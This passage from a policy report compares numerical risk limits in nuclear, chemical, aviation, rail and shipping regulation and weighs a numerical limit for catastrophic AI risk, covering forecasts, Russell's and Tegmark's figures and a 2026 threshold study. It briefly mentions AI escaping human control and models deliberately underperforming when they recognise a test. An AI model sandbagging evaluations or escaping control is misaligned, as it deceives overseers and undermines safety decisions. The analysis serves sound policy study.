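The highest national figure for the tolerable risk of one person's death is 200 times the lowest. For an accident that kills everyone, the frequency allowed under the British societal-risk line is 80 billion times that allowed under the Dutch line. The United States has no societal line, and its goal for individual risk is 400,000 times the British frequency for an accident that kills everyone.

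The physicist Adrian Kent made a similar calculation as a serious proposal. Before the RHIC particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create a particle that would consume the Earth. They thought their theories ruled this out, but also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. One team used the survival of stars to estimate that the risk was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called this limit safe.

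Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that limit by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. Kent then derived a stricter limit from British rules for radioactive waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk to the most exposed people below 1 in a million. If an accident at that limit would kill about five of them, an accident that would kill all 6 billion people must have a yearly probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵ to cause the same number of expected deaths.

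Kent notes that the exposed group can number a few hundred rather than five. With 300 people, the limit would be sixty times looser. Kent also considered future generations. If 10 billion people live at any time, each for 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives. That lowers the limit to about 1 in 10²² per year, close to the Dutch figure, without giving large accidents any extra weight.

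### Why neither end is a usable target

Nobody could show that an activity meets the Dutch figure. The Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years, which is about as long a safety record as anyone could hope for. Under the most favourable assumptions, that record implies that the collider's risk was below 2 in 10¹¹ over ten years. Per year, this limit is still about 100 billion times the Dutch figure. Any argument for a lower risk has to rest on theory, and the chance of a mistake in the theory is far greater than 1 in 10²³. Enforcing the figure would in effect ban every activity with a conceivable route to global catastrophe, whatever its benefits. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that agencies sometimes accept much higher risks when they think the benefits are greater.

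The figure is also extrapolated from a rule for filling stations to accidents millions of times larger than any they could cause. On Høj's scale, the death of everyone would cost about 4 × 10²⁶ francs, trillions of times what the world produces in a year. The British line has a milder form of the same problem, because it permits the event once in 800 billion years, a rate no record could confirm.

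The individual limits are far too loose for extinction risks, because they do not depend on how many people share the risk. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 10,000 per year, humanity would have about a 1 percent chance of dying out each century. Each country also uses its limit alongside other protections, such as the British duty to reduce risk and the American engineering rules. Even the American limit, on its own, is far above the natural risk of extinction from a large asteroid, which Kent puts at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year.

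Some physicists and officials proposed that an experiment would be acceptable if it were less likely than an asteroid to end humanity. Kent replied that an unavoidable natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one, and that people might in any case learn to deflect asteroids.

Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly used a figure much closer to the individual limits. In an interview published in 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded 3 in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question at Los Alamos, later suggested that Compton had made the figure up, and said it was far too large as an estimate of the risk. His objection left open whether a risk of 3 in a million would have been acceptable.

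## Numbers that states have agreed on and numbers they have not

National rules imply very different limits on the probability of an accident that kills everyone, but governments have sometimes settled on the same or nearly the same number for a single industry. They have tried this for reactors, chemical plants, aircraft, trains and ships, with different results.

### Reactors: similar numbers without a treaty

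The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, asks its members about every five years how they use probabilistic safety assessment. Its latest survey covers 2024 and draws on more than twenty regulators and technical bodies. Gordon and colleagues summarised it in July 2026 and reported strong convergence. Typical figures are about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactive material.

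Regulators agree most closely about new plants. Of the ten that gave the survey a core damage figure specifically for new plants, nine chose 1 in 100,000, three as a limit and six as an objective. Figures for existing plants range from 1 in a million in the Netherlands to 1 in 10,000 in several countries, including China and Hungary.

| Regulator | Core damage at new plants, per reactor-year | Large release from new plants, per reactor-year |
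|---|---|---|
| Canada | Objective of 1 in 100,000 | Objective of 1 in a million |
| China | Objective of 1 in 100,000 | Objective of 1 in a million |
| Finland | Limit of 1 in 100,000 | Limit of 1 in 2 million |
| Hungary | Limit of 1 in 100,000 | Limit of 1 in a million |
| Netherlands | Limit of 1 in a million | No number; large early releases must be "practically eliminated" |

The common figures match the advice of an expert group set up by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. The group published objectives for core damage of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year at existing plants and 1 in 100,000 at future ones. It also wanted large releases to be at least ten times rarer than core damage, which means at most 1 in a million per reactor-year at future plants. China, Hungary, Romania, Slovenia and South Korea use exactly these two core damage figures.

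No state had to adopt this advice. IAEA standards bind the agency itself and the projects it assists, but each state decides how to use them elsewhere. In its 2024 guide to reactor risk calculations, the IAEA gives the pair only as an example in a footnote, and says that footnotes are not an integral part of the text. According to the guide, some states treat such values as aims and others as strict limits.

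States also copied one another's criteria. The NRC had used 1 in 10,000 for a large core melt in its 1983 trial policy, years before the advisory group published its figures. Mexico, Romania, Spain and Taiwan now judge plant changes by the NRC's criteria or similar ones. The American benchmarks are easy to borrow because they also fit other countries' everyday risks. *Analysis of different quantitative safety goals for nuclear power plants* (Kim and Kim, 2018) applied the American 0.1 percent rule to accident and cancer death rates in several countries. In most of them, a plant that met the benchmarks for core damage and large early releases would also meet the rule.

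States with matching numbers agree less closely than it appears, because their regulators define a large release differently. IAEA (2025) lists four types of definition, based on the quantity of radioactive material, the share of the core's contents, the dose to the most exposed person, or whether the consequences are unacceptable. Canada, Finland, Japan, Romania and South Korea use 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a long-lived substance that contaminates land. Swedish operators use 0.1 percent of the core's contents, and the Czech operator uses a release of 1 percent of the caesium within ten hours of fuel damage.

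Kim and Kim trace the figure of 100 terabecquerels to 0.1 percent of the caesium in a fairly small reactor, with a heat output of 1,800 megawatts. In a reactor of that size, the Czech threshold would be 1,000 terabecquerels. Kim and Kim simulated releases of both sizes from a larger reactor. Doses over four days stayed below the level for sheltering or evacuation in most of the surrounding area after the smaller release, but exceeded it in several areas after the larger one. Two regulators could therefore both set a limit of 1 in a million for accidents of very different severity.

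Most of these figures also cover only one reactor, even when a site has several. Gordon and colleagues report that regulators have paid more attention to whole sites since three cores melted at Fukushima.

Attempts to go further have produced frameworks for safety goals, but no agreed numbers. Regulators cooperate on reviews of new reactor designs through the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP). MDEP's *The Structure and Application of High Level Safety Goals* (2011) explains that differences between national requirements were hard to resolve because regulators had derived them from different principles, for particular technologies. The programme proposed a common way to derive detailed goals from general ones, and said it was not trying to set the goals themselves. IAEA's *Hierarchical Structure of Safety Goals for Nuclear Installations* (2019) takes a similar approach. But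 most countries were already using 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million for new water-cooled reactors in 2011, so regulators had converged without negotiating common numbers.

### The treaty on nuclear safety

The main treaty on reactor safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, contains no risk figure. According to the IAEA, experts who met in December 1991 to advise on the treaty thought it should emphasise general principles and procedures over technical details. Its preamble commits states to "fundamental safety principles" rather than "detailed safety standards".

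After Fukushima, Switzerland tried to make the treaty stricter, again without a number. In December 2013 it proposed adding two sentences to the article on design and construction. New plants would have to be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. The same objectives would also be used to identify improvements at existing plants.

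The treaty's members voted by a two-thirds majority in 2014 to hold a conference on the proposal, but the conference worked by consensus, so a few opponents could block the proposal. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) records that the members met in Vienna on 9 February 2015, concluded that they could not agree on the amendment, and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The declaration keeps much of the Swiss wording for new plants. States are to assess the safety of existing plants regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time. National rules are to take IAEA standards into account, and states report on their progress to one another. The declaration is a political commitment and does not change the treaty.

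Anonymous diplomats told Swissinfo that the United States, the largest producer of nuclear power, and Russia, the largest exporter of reactors, had resisted stricter rules. The Japan Times (2015) reported that opponents argued an amendment would get stuck in national parliaments. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the conference and later became head of the IAEA, also worried that members would end up under two different sets of rules.

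Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, called the outcome a success for Switzerland in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes him as saying that "the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide wasn't achieved" without the support of major nuclear countries. Most of the Swiss aims had survived, though they had no legal force.

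The conference shows that states may refuse a binding duty even when it contains no number, particularly if it covers plants that are already running. Nobody proposed a number there, so the conference is not evidence that states would refuse one.

### Chemical plants: a duty to keep a distance

European Union law requires member states to keep suitable distances between hazardous sites and homes, but it does not set a maximum acceptable risk. The second Seveso Directive introduced the requirement in 1996, and the third kept it in 2012. Basta and colleagues wrote that risk in land-use planning has a "strictly national character", because member states developed their methods independently, without common principles.

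A European working group began studying those methods in 1996, when, according to Christou and colleagues, most member states had no settled approach. After the Toulouse explosion, a 2003 amendment asked the European Commission to draw up guidelines for a database of accident scenarios and risk data. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, coordinated the work.

The working group first agreed on the principles that similar situations should lead to broadly similar outcomes, restrictions should be proportional to the risk, and people should be able to understand how authorities decide. At a meeting in Malta in September 2009, national experts then agreed on common accident scenarios for LPG, chlorine and ammonia. Each scenario shows where the substance could escape, what could follow, and which safety barriers might justify leaving the scenario out.

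The group deliberately kept decision thresholds out of the database, so experts could agree on how a chlorine tank might leak while each country decided how close to it people may live. For the chlorine store, a planner in any member state would select the substance and the type of tank and get the same list of possible leaks. The planner would then judge each leak by national criteria and, if the result was unacceptable, look up measures that could make the leak rarer or smaller.

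Christou and colleagues attribute the national differences to history, administration and culture. Governments also had little reason to give up their own rules, because a chemical store stays where it is and its risk falls mostly on people nearby. The Netherlands loses little if Germany plans differently. A shared limit could also make existing neighbourhoods illegal, as the Dutch found with their LPG stations.

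### Aviation: numbers for a shared sky

Aircraft from all countries use the same routes, and much of the airspace is over oceans, where no state is sovereign. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for aviation, therefore helps states agree on how far apart aircraft must fly. To judge whether a spacing is safe, it uses a target level of safety of 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours for each dimension in which aircraft could collide (sideways, lengthways and vertically). ICAO chose this figure for route systems introduced after 2000; the earlier figure was 20 per billion. The target is in guidance attached to ICAO's rules on air traffic services, so it is not itself a binding standard.

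States applied the target when they halved the vertical spacing between high-flying jets from 2,000 feet to 1,000. They reserved half of it, 2.5 per billion, for equipment errors, such as a faulty altimeter, and the rest for human mistakes, such as climbing to the wrong level. ICAO's calculation for equipment assumed that an aircraft meets 2.5 oncoming aircraft per hour at a neighbouring level and is directly in line with 5.8 percent of them. To meet the target, the chance that height errors use up the whole 1,000 feet could then be at most 1.7 in 100 million:

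2.5 × 0.058 × 1.7 in 100 million = 2.5 in a billion per flight hour

Collisions are too rare for anyone to measure this rate directly, but regional agencies can measure how far aircraft stray from their assigned heights. Small errors are common, and analysts use them to estimate how often a very large one would occur. The estimate depends on a statistical model, but it starts from measurements that every state can check.

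If aircraft flew 100 million hours a year with the risk exactly at the vertical target, there would be 0.5 fatal accidents a year. ICAO counts a collision as two accidents because it destroys two aircraft, so that is one collision about every four years.

Regulators in the United States and the EU use the one-in-a-billion figure per flight hour for each aircraft-system failure condition that could destroy the aircraft. The figure is based on accident records. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, which gave an overall objective of one in ten million per flight hour for all of an aircraft's systems. One in a billion is each failure condition's share of that total.

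Manufacturers benefit from a common figure because they sell the same aircraft worldwide. States benefit because, under the Chicago Convention of 1944, they must recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. But recognition depends on states trusting one another's calculations. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would correct such a malfunction within seconds. China's regulator grounded the aircraft before the American one, and the European regulator carried out its own review before it let the aircraft fly again. All three regulators accepted the same figure, but the Chinese and European regulators no longer relied on the American judgement that the aircraft met it.

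### Railways: a common figure and national records

The EU has two kinds of number for railways. One is the national reference values, which the Commission began setting in 2010 from each country's own safety record. They measure deaths per train-kilometre, counting a serious injury as a tenth of a death. There are separate values for groups such as passengers, staff, people at level crossings and trespassers, and one for society as a whole. Some countries' values for society as a whole are more than ten times as high as others'.

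Each country must keep its railways at least as safe as its own reference value. All countries also share a common safety target, which equals the highest national value or ten times the European average, whichever is lower. Nearly every country met the common target from the start because the Commission had derived it from their existing records. The system can therefore stop railways from becoming less safe, but it does not require the more dangerous ones to catch up.

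The other number applies to electronic and similar technical systems, such as those that control signals. In 2015 the Commission added harmonised design targets to its common method for assessing risk. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the target is at most one such failure in a billion operating hours. If the accident would affect only a few people but could kill at least one, the target is at most one in ten million hours. For equipment that runs all year, these rates come to about 9 in a million and 9 in 10,000 per year.

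A manufacturer that meets the target doesn't have to reduce that risk further, and can use the result in other member states under the same conditions without arguing again about what risk is acceptable. The rule is binding EU law, but it has two exceptions. A state may demand more if that is necessary to keep its existing level of safety, and a developer may use a weaker target if it shows that the country's level of safety will not fall. The targets don't apply to purely mechanical equipment or to a country's railways as a whole.

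### Ships: criteria for making rules

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body for shipping, suggests risk criteria in its guidelines for formal safety assessment, a method for comparing the costs and benefits of proposed rules. The highest tolerable risk of death is 1 in 1,000 per year for crew and 1 in 10,000 per year for passengers and people on shore. A risk below 1 in a million per year is negligible. These figures match the boundaries of the British bands. For new ships, the suggested targets for crew and passengers are ten times stricter.

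The criteria help governments decide whether a new rule is worthwhile, not whether a particular ship may sail. A state does not have to adopt a rule just because a calculation supports it. The guidelines also give an indicative cost of about $3 million for preventing one death, which can matter more than the risk limits when most ships are already in the middle band.

Shared criteria did not prevent a long dispute over bulk carriers, the ships that carry ore, coal and grain. In 2002 IMO's safety committee agreed in principle to require double sides on large new bulk carriers, after studies suggested that the extra steel was worth its cost. In 2004, after further analysis challenged those studies, the committee made double sides optional. Governments had accepted the same general method but disagreed about what the measure would cost and how many lives it would save.

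### Why some numbers became common

| Case | Common number | Force | Does the equipment cross borders? | What states can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors, new plants | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for core damage | Advice | No, but fallout can | Three accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years |
| Chemical plants | None | Law requires suitable distances | No | Standard failure frequencies with a weak basis |
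| Aircraft spacing | 5 in a billion per flight hour in each dimension | Guidance | Yes | Measured errors in height and position |
| Aircraft systems | 1 in a billion per flight hour for each failure condition | Guidance on certification rules | Yes | Component tests and accident records |
| Railway electronics | 1 in a billion per operating hour for the worst failures | EU law | Often | Component tests and accident records |
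| Ships | 1 in 1,000 per year for crew | Suggested criteria | Yes | Accident records |

Equipment that crosses borders gives each state a way to enforce a standard, because it can refuse to let an aircraft land or a train enter. Owners also want a single standard, so that one approval is enough, and a company that offers a frontier AI model in many countries has a similar interest. Harm that crosses borders has been less effective in getting states to agree. The Convention on Nuclear Safety recognises that accidents can affect other countries, but a country downwind of an unsafe reactor has no power over its permit. It can object during the treaty's reviews, but the owner can keep running the plant.

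Good data helps states check a number, but they haven't needed it to choose one. Regulators converged on a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for new reactors, although experience can't confirm it. If the true frequency were exactly that, the chance of seeing no core damage would fall to 5 percent only after about 300,000 reactor-years. With about 440 reactors running, that would take almost 700 years. The lack of data matters less when the number is an objective, because nobody closes a plant for missing it. Aviation's target for the spacing between aircraft can play a more direct role in decisions because height errors are common enough to measure.

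The agreed numbers also cover narrow technical questions. The railway figure applies to one function of an electronic system, and the aviation figures apply to one failure condition or one direction of collision. An engineer can agree to them without deciding how much danger a society should accept in total. A limit for chemical plants, by contrast, would determine where towns may build and which homes would have to be removed. The reactor figures are broader than the railway one, but core damage is still an event inside the plant. States can agree to make it rare while disagreeing about how many deaths would be tolerable.

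States also kept the freedom to be stricter. The Netherlands and India set reactor limits of 1 in a million for core damage, a tenth of the advisory figure for new plants. Railway law has an explicit exception for countries with a high level of safety, and EU countries can choose any risk limit for chemical plants. As a result, the common number is a poor guide to the protection people actually have.

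The Swiss proposal would also have let states be stricter, so this freedom can't explain why it failed. It differed from the successful cases in what it required of existing equipment. The IAEA's advisory group set a looser figure for existing reactors than for future ones, ICAO applied its stricter spacing target to new route systems, and the EU based its railway values on what each country had already achieved. Switzerland wanted a treaty to set the same objectives for old and new reactors, and two of the countries with the most to lose from that opposed it.

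## Arguments for and against a numerical limit on catastrophic AI risk

The numerical risk limits that states share mostly concern narrow failures, such as a wrong altimeter reading or a damaged reactor core. A limit on catastrophic AI risk would have to cover very different dangers, including biological attacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. Advocates want a limit because AI companies already impose such risks on everybody without stating how much risk would be too much. Critics doubt that anyone can yet calculate the risk well enough to compare it with a limit.

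### Why advocates want a number

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out the arguments that much of the current debate builds on. It defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. Without a threshold, a company that releases a model might implicitly accept, for example, a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Once the company has built the model, it also has strong reasons to argue that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, which is harder if it has already published a limit.

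A number also lets a company compare different dangers. If it expresses the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can see whether it spends too much on preventing one and too little on the other. Because a limit on risk doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, it doesn't become outdated when better ones appear.

Capability tests alone can't show whether a model meets a numerical limit. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) notes that a capability score is only an input to a risk calculation. A high score in hacking doesn't show how many criminals would use the model, whom they would attack or how much damage they would do. The paper outlines a system in which developers would trace each path from a hazard to a harm and estimate its likelihood and severity. Independent experts would audit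 the work, and a regulator would compare the result with a preset tolerance before certifying the model.

In 2025, Siméon Campos led a proposal for a complete risk management framework. According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the framework adapts established practice in nuclear power and aviation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on how they define their risk tolerance. Ideally, a company would state an amount of harm, in deaths or economic damage, and the highest probability of that harm it would accept. One company got no marks for this because it calculated risk scores but never stated which score was too high.

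Advocates also appeal to precedent. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and developers must show that they meet it. In AI, companies mostly do both. The paper adds that several industries got their rules only after an accident. The United States, for instance, passed a safety law for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Waiting for an accident before regulating AI would be a poor approach if the accident could be irreversible.

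### Risks that no factory could impose

One argument for a limit is that AI experts see a much higher risk of catastrophe in their own technology than regulators allow from a factory. A researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew public attention to these beliefs. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent or sometimes far higher.

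These forecasts usually have no stated period. If the 10 percent applies to the next 30 years and the risk is the same each year, the yearly risk is about 1 in 285. Even if the catastrophe killed only 50 people, it would be more than 17 times likelier than Britain tolerates for such an accident at a major industrial site. If it killed everyone, each person's yearly risk would be about 3,500 times the Dutch limit for people living near a chemical plant. Even if the forecasters were overestimating the risk a thousandfold, it would still exceed the Dutch limit.

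This is a strong argument because it doesn't need a precise estimate. The calculations for the European ammonia store also differed widely, yet all of them put it above the Dutch line. However, the argument needs the forecasts to be roughly right, and they are opinions rather than calculations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Someone who thinks the true chance is close to zero will not accept the forecasts as a starting point, even divided by a thousand.

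People have not accepted these risks in HSE's sense of the word either. Axios describes a panic when millions of people learned of the forecasts. The comparison with factories therefore shows that governments regulate the two risks inconsistently, not that the public accepts the larger one.

### The figures people have proposed

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned for regulation, bases his argument on nuclear safety in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He reasons that if the acceptable chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

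Russell's starting point is ten times stricter than the strictest national limits on core damage. If he had started from 1 in 100,000, the usual objective for new reactors, the same reasoning would have allowed a chance of extinction of 1 in a million to 1 in ten million. On the other hand, he requires extinction to be only 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown, although it would kill millions of times more people. An FN line with a slope of −1 would set a far lower limit.

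Russell's last step implies that AI now carries a risk of about 1 in 1,000. That is lower than the company leaders' forecasts listed in the same article, if those forecasts cover the next few decades.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, draws on the precedent of the first atomic bomb test. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. Tegmark estimates a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to the Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

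The constant is a probability for a single attempt to keep control. If people had to repeat the attempt, the chance of still being in control would shrink each time. With a 10 percent chance of failure every year, that chance would fall below one half after about seven years. A limit on the constant would therefore have to state how many attempts it covers.

The name refers to the limit Arthur Compton reportedly set on the chance that the atomic bomb would set fire to the air or the sea. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* confirms the figure of 3 in a million from Pearl Buck's article. The Guardian gives slightly less than 1 in 3 million, while Engels and colleagues give 3 in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal. The highest of these figures is about 90 times the lowest.

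Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that the physicists who calculated whether a nuclear weapon could ignite the atmosphere found it "incredibly impossible". They compared the energy that burning air would produce with the energy it would lose, and deliberately exaggerated the danger in their calculations. Their confidence came from a physical argument with a wide safety margin, and nobody has a comparable argument for advanced AI.

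| Source of the figure | Figure | Event | Period | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | Human extinction | Per year, by analogy with reactors | Limit |
| Arthur Compton, according to Pearl Buck | 3 in a million | The bomb ignites the air or sea | One project | Limit |
| Max Tegmark | 90% | Highly advanced AI poses an existential threat | None given | Estimate |
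| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity | None given | Estimate |
| Elon Musk | 20% | The same | None given | Estimate |
| Sundar Pichai, head of Google | 10% | The same | None given | Estimate |

Only Russell's figure is a proposed limit for AI. Russell also told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. If there are several limits, somebody has to check the total risk they allow. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches. Regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total.

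### Why critics think it is too early

At the AI Action Summit in 2025, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought together AI companies, researchers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises their discussion of the numerical thresholds used in those industries under the heading "Beware the analogy". Some participants objected to the comparison because frontier AI is new and constantly changing, there is little data on past incidents, and a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many ways to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

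Nuclear regulators also had little accident data when the NRC published its first numerical goals in 1983, since Three Mile Island was the only serious accident at an American power reactor. But reactor engineers could break the plant down into pumps, valves and pipes, for which they had failure records, and work out which combinations of failures would damage the core. AI developers have no such list of parts. Touzet and colleagues explain that a model's internal structure comes from an optimisation process, so its developers have no blueprint of how it works.

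Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that reactor-style assessment assumes analysts can name most failures in advance, whereas language models work in open-ended settings and can make errors that are not apparent from their output. Analysts would therefore disagree about which scenarios to include before they estimated any probabilities, much as the French and Dutch institutes did for an ordinary fuel depot.

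Deliberate misuse adds a difficulty that chemical plants seldom face, because attackers look for weak points and try something else if one route is blocked. The information needed to estimate the risk of such attacks is also divided. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about who wants to cause harm.

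A limit could also bias the estimates it relies on. If a company can release a model only when its estimated risk is below the limit, it has a reason to choose optimistic assumptions, and the estimates are uncertain enough to allow them. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors each estimate one step of a biological attack, so that none of them could control the overall estimate. Regulators could also make their own estimates, though this would take considerable expertise.

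Competition creates another loophole. When AI adds to an existing danger, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would normally limit only the added risk. But if the baseline for measuring that risk includes rivals' models, a company can argue that its own model adds almost nothing, because criminals could use another one. If every company argued this, the total risk could rise without any of them exceeding the limit.

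Some OECD participants were less worried about the calculation than about the value judgement it hides. Any threshold reflects a judgement about how safe is safe enough, and a precise probability can make that judgement look like a technical finding. Koessler and colleagues agree that the judgement is hard. Shipping regulators, for example, looked to aviation to decide how much benefit should outweigh one death, and used company revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute to science. Koessler and colleagues respond that companies already make these judgements in private whenever they release a model, which is a reason to begin the public discussion early.

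Many critics of a numerical limit prefer capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability that trigger extra safeguards. Evaluators can test whether a model reaches a threshold, and governments can repeat the test. But these thresholds measure what a model could help someone do, not how likely anyone is to do it. They can therefore be too strict where other obstacles would stop an attack, and they can allow more risk in one field than in another.

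Koessler and colleagues propose that companies define a tolerable level of risk, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. If risk estimates became more reliable, the risk limit could play a larger part. They regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to set the limit.

### A worked attempt from July 2026

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive common minimum thresholds for cyberattacks, biological attacks and the automation of AI research. A company could adopt a stricter threshold but not a looser one. For the two kinds of attack, they start from expected harm:

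expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Analysts calculate this for each type of attack, with and without AI. They add up the differences and multiply the total by a factor for how easily attackers can access the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use online.

For cyberattacks, the authors took an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided it among ten types of attack and estimated what a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add. One type is ransomware against large companies, which they put at 50,000 attempts a year without AI. If AI adds 10 percent more attempts, 60 percent of these succeed and each success costs $4 million, the extra harm is

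5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion per year

All ten types total $67.9 billion. The paper compares this with $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

| Who can use the model | Extra harm per year | Compared with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, and they can download and alter it | $135.8 billion | 136 times |
| Anyone, online | $67.9 billion | 68 times |
| Anyone, online, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | 39 times |
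| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | A third |
| The company's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion | Less than a hundredth |

By this calculation, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what open online access gives them.

The paper describes all these values as illustrative. The ten attack types' shares were chosen to add up to $500 billion, and the access factors are not based on measurements. The paper also estimates the success rate for attacks on large companies in two ways, which give 60 percent and 8.4 percent. With the lower figure, the extra ransomware harm falls from $12 billion to $1.7 billion. The calculation also leaves out how AI helps defenders. Even so, the estimated extra harm from open online access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of estimates for the cost of cybercrime.

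A more serious problem is that most of the total comes from common crimes. About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from crimes such as invoice fraud and password theft, the latter at around $10,000 per theft. California's $1 billion figure refers to a single incident, while the study adds up a year of mostly small ones. A model that could not complete one attack on a company network would still score about $50 billion. An annual total therefore hardly distinguishes a model that could cause a catastrophe from one that makes petty fraud easier, and any total of expected deaths has the same weakness.

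The threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyberattacks applies when a model completes all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network within a fixed computing budget. It does not depend on the dollar figures. No model had completed the attack before April 2026. Then GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues also want higher thresholds for models that find unknown software flaws or break into well-defended targets.

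This test is easy to check, but the result depends on the number of runs. The test requires the lower end of the margin of error for the success rate to be above zero, which happens as soon as a model succeeds once. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has only a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. The paper therefore requires the number of runs to be fixed in advance.

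### Too little evidence on biology

Anterola and colleagues could not set a threshold for biological attacks. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of completing each one. Analysts of cybercrime can compare such chances with records of real break-ins, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can observe how often people try, how often they succeed or how many would die.

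There is also no test that covers the whole chain. The newest models score near the maximum on written questions about planning, so those questions no longer separate one model from another. Trials in which people plan laboratory work with a model's help are more realistic. In Anthropic's trials, participants with one model scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and participants with its successor scored 1.97 times as high, but the next model seemed slightly less helpful. The published figures had no margins of error. A model that recognises a test may also perform worse on purpose.

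One proposed threshold, which would require better expert estimates than are now available, would apply when AI raised the chance of a successful attack by a preset factor, such as two. Most of the increase would have to come from the physical and practical stages of an attack, which are now the main obstacles.

That condition matters because a ratio alone can mislead. Suppose planning succeeds half the time, and the other five stages together succeed once in 10,000 attempts. A model that made planning certain to succeed would double the overall chance of success, but only from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues make the same point by noting that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks.

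For the automation of AI research, the authors gave up on estimating harm and measured speed. Their threshold applies if AI makes progress at least five times faster than its past trend for at least three months. They derived it from the companies' own wording. Anthropic's policy refers to twice the normal rate, which over a year yields 12 extra months of progress. Five times the rate for three months yields the same:

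(5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months

By their measure, which combines many benchmarks, Mythos Preview represented progress about 2.7 times faster than the earlier trend, not fast enough to cross the threshold.

### What analysts could estimate now

The evidence is best for cyberattacks. Analysts have incident records, simulated networks and experts who can compare their guesses with real cases. They could probably judge whether one way of releasing a model would add far more harm than another, though the July study shows that estimates of the amount of harm remain rough. They can estimate some stages of a biological attack but not the whole. For loss of control, the Singapore Consensus proposes that researchers try to calculate how often particular methods of supervising AI would fail, which would provide at least one part of an estimate.

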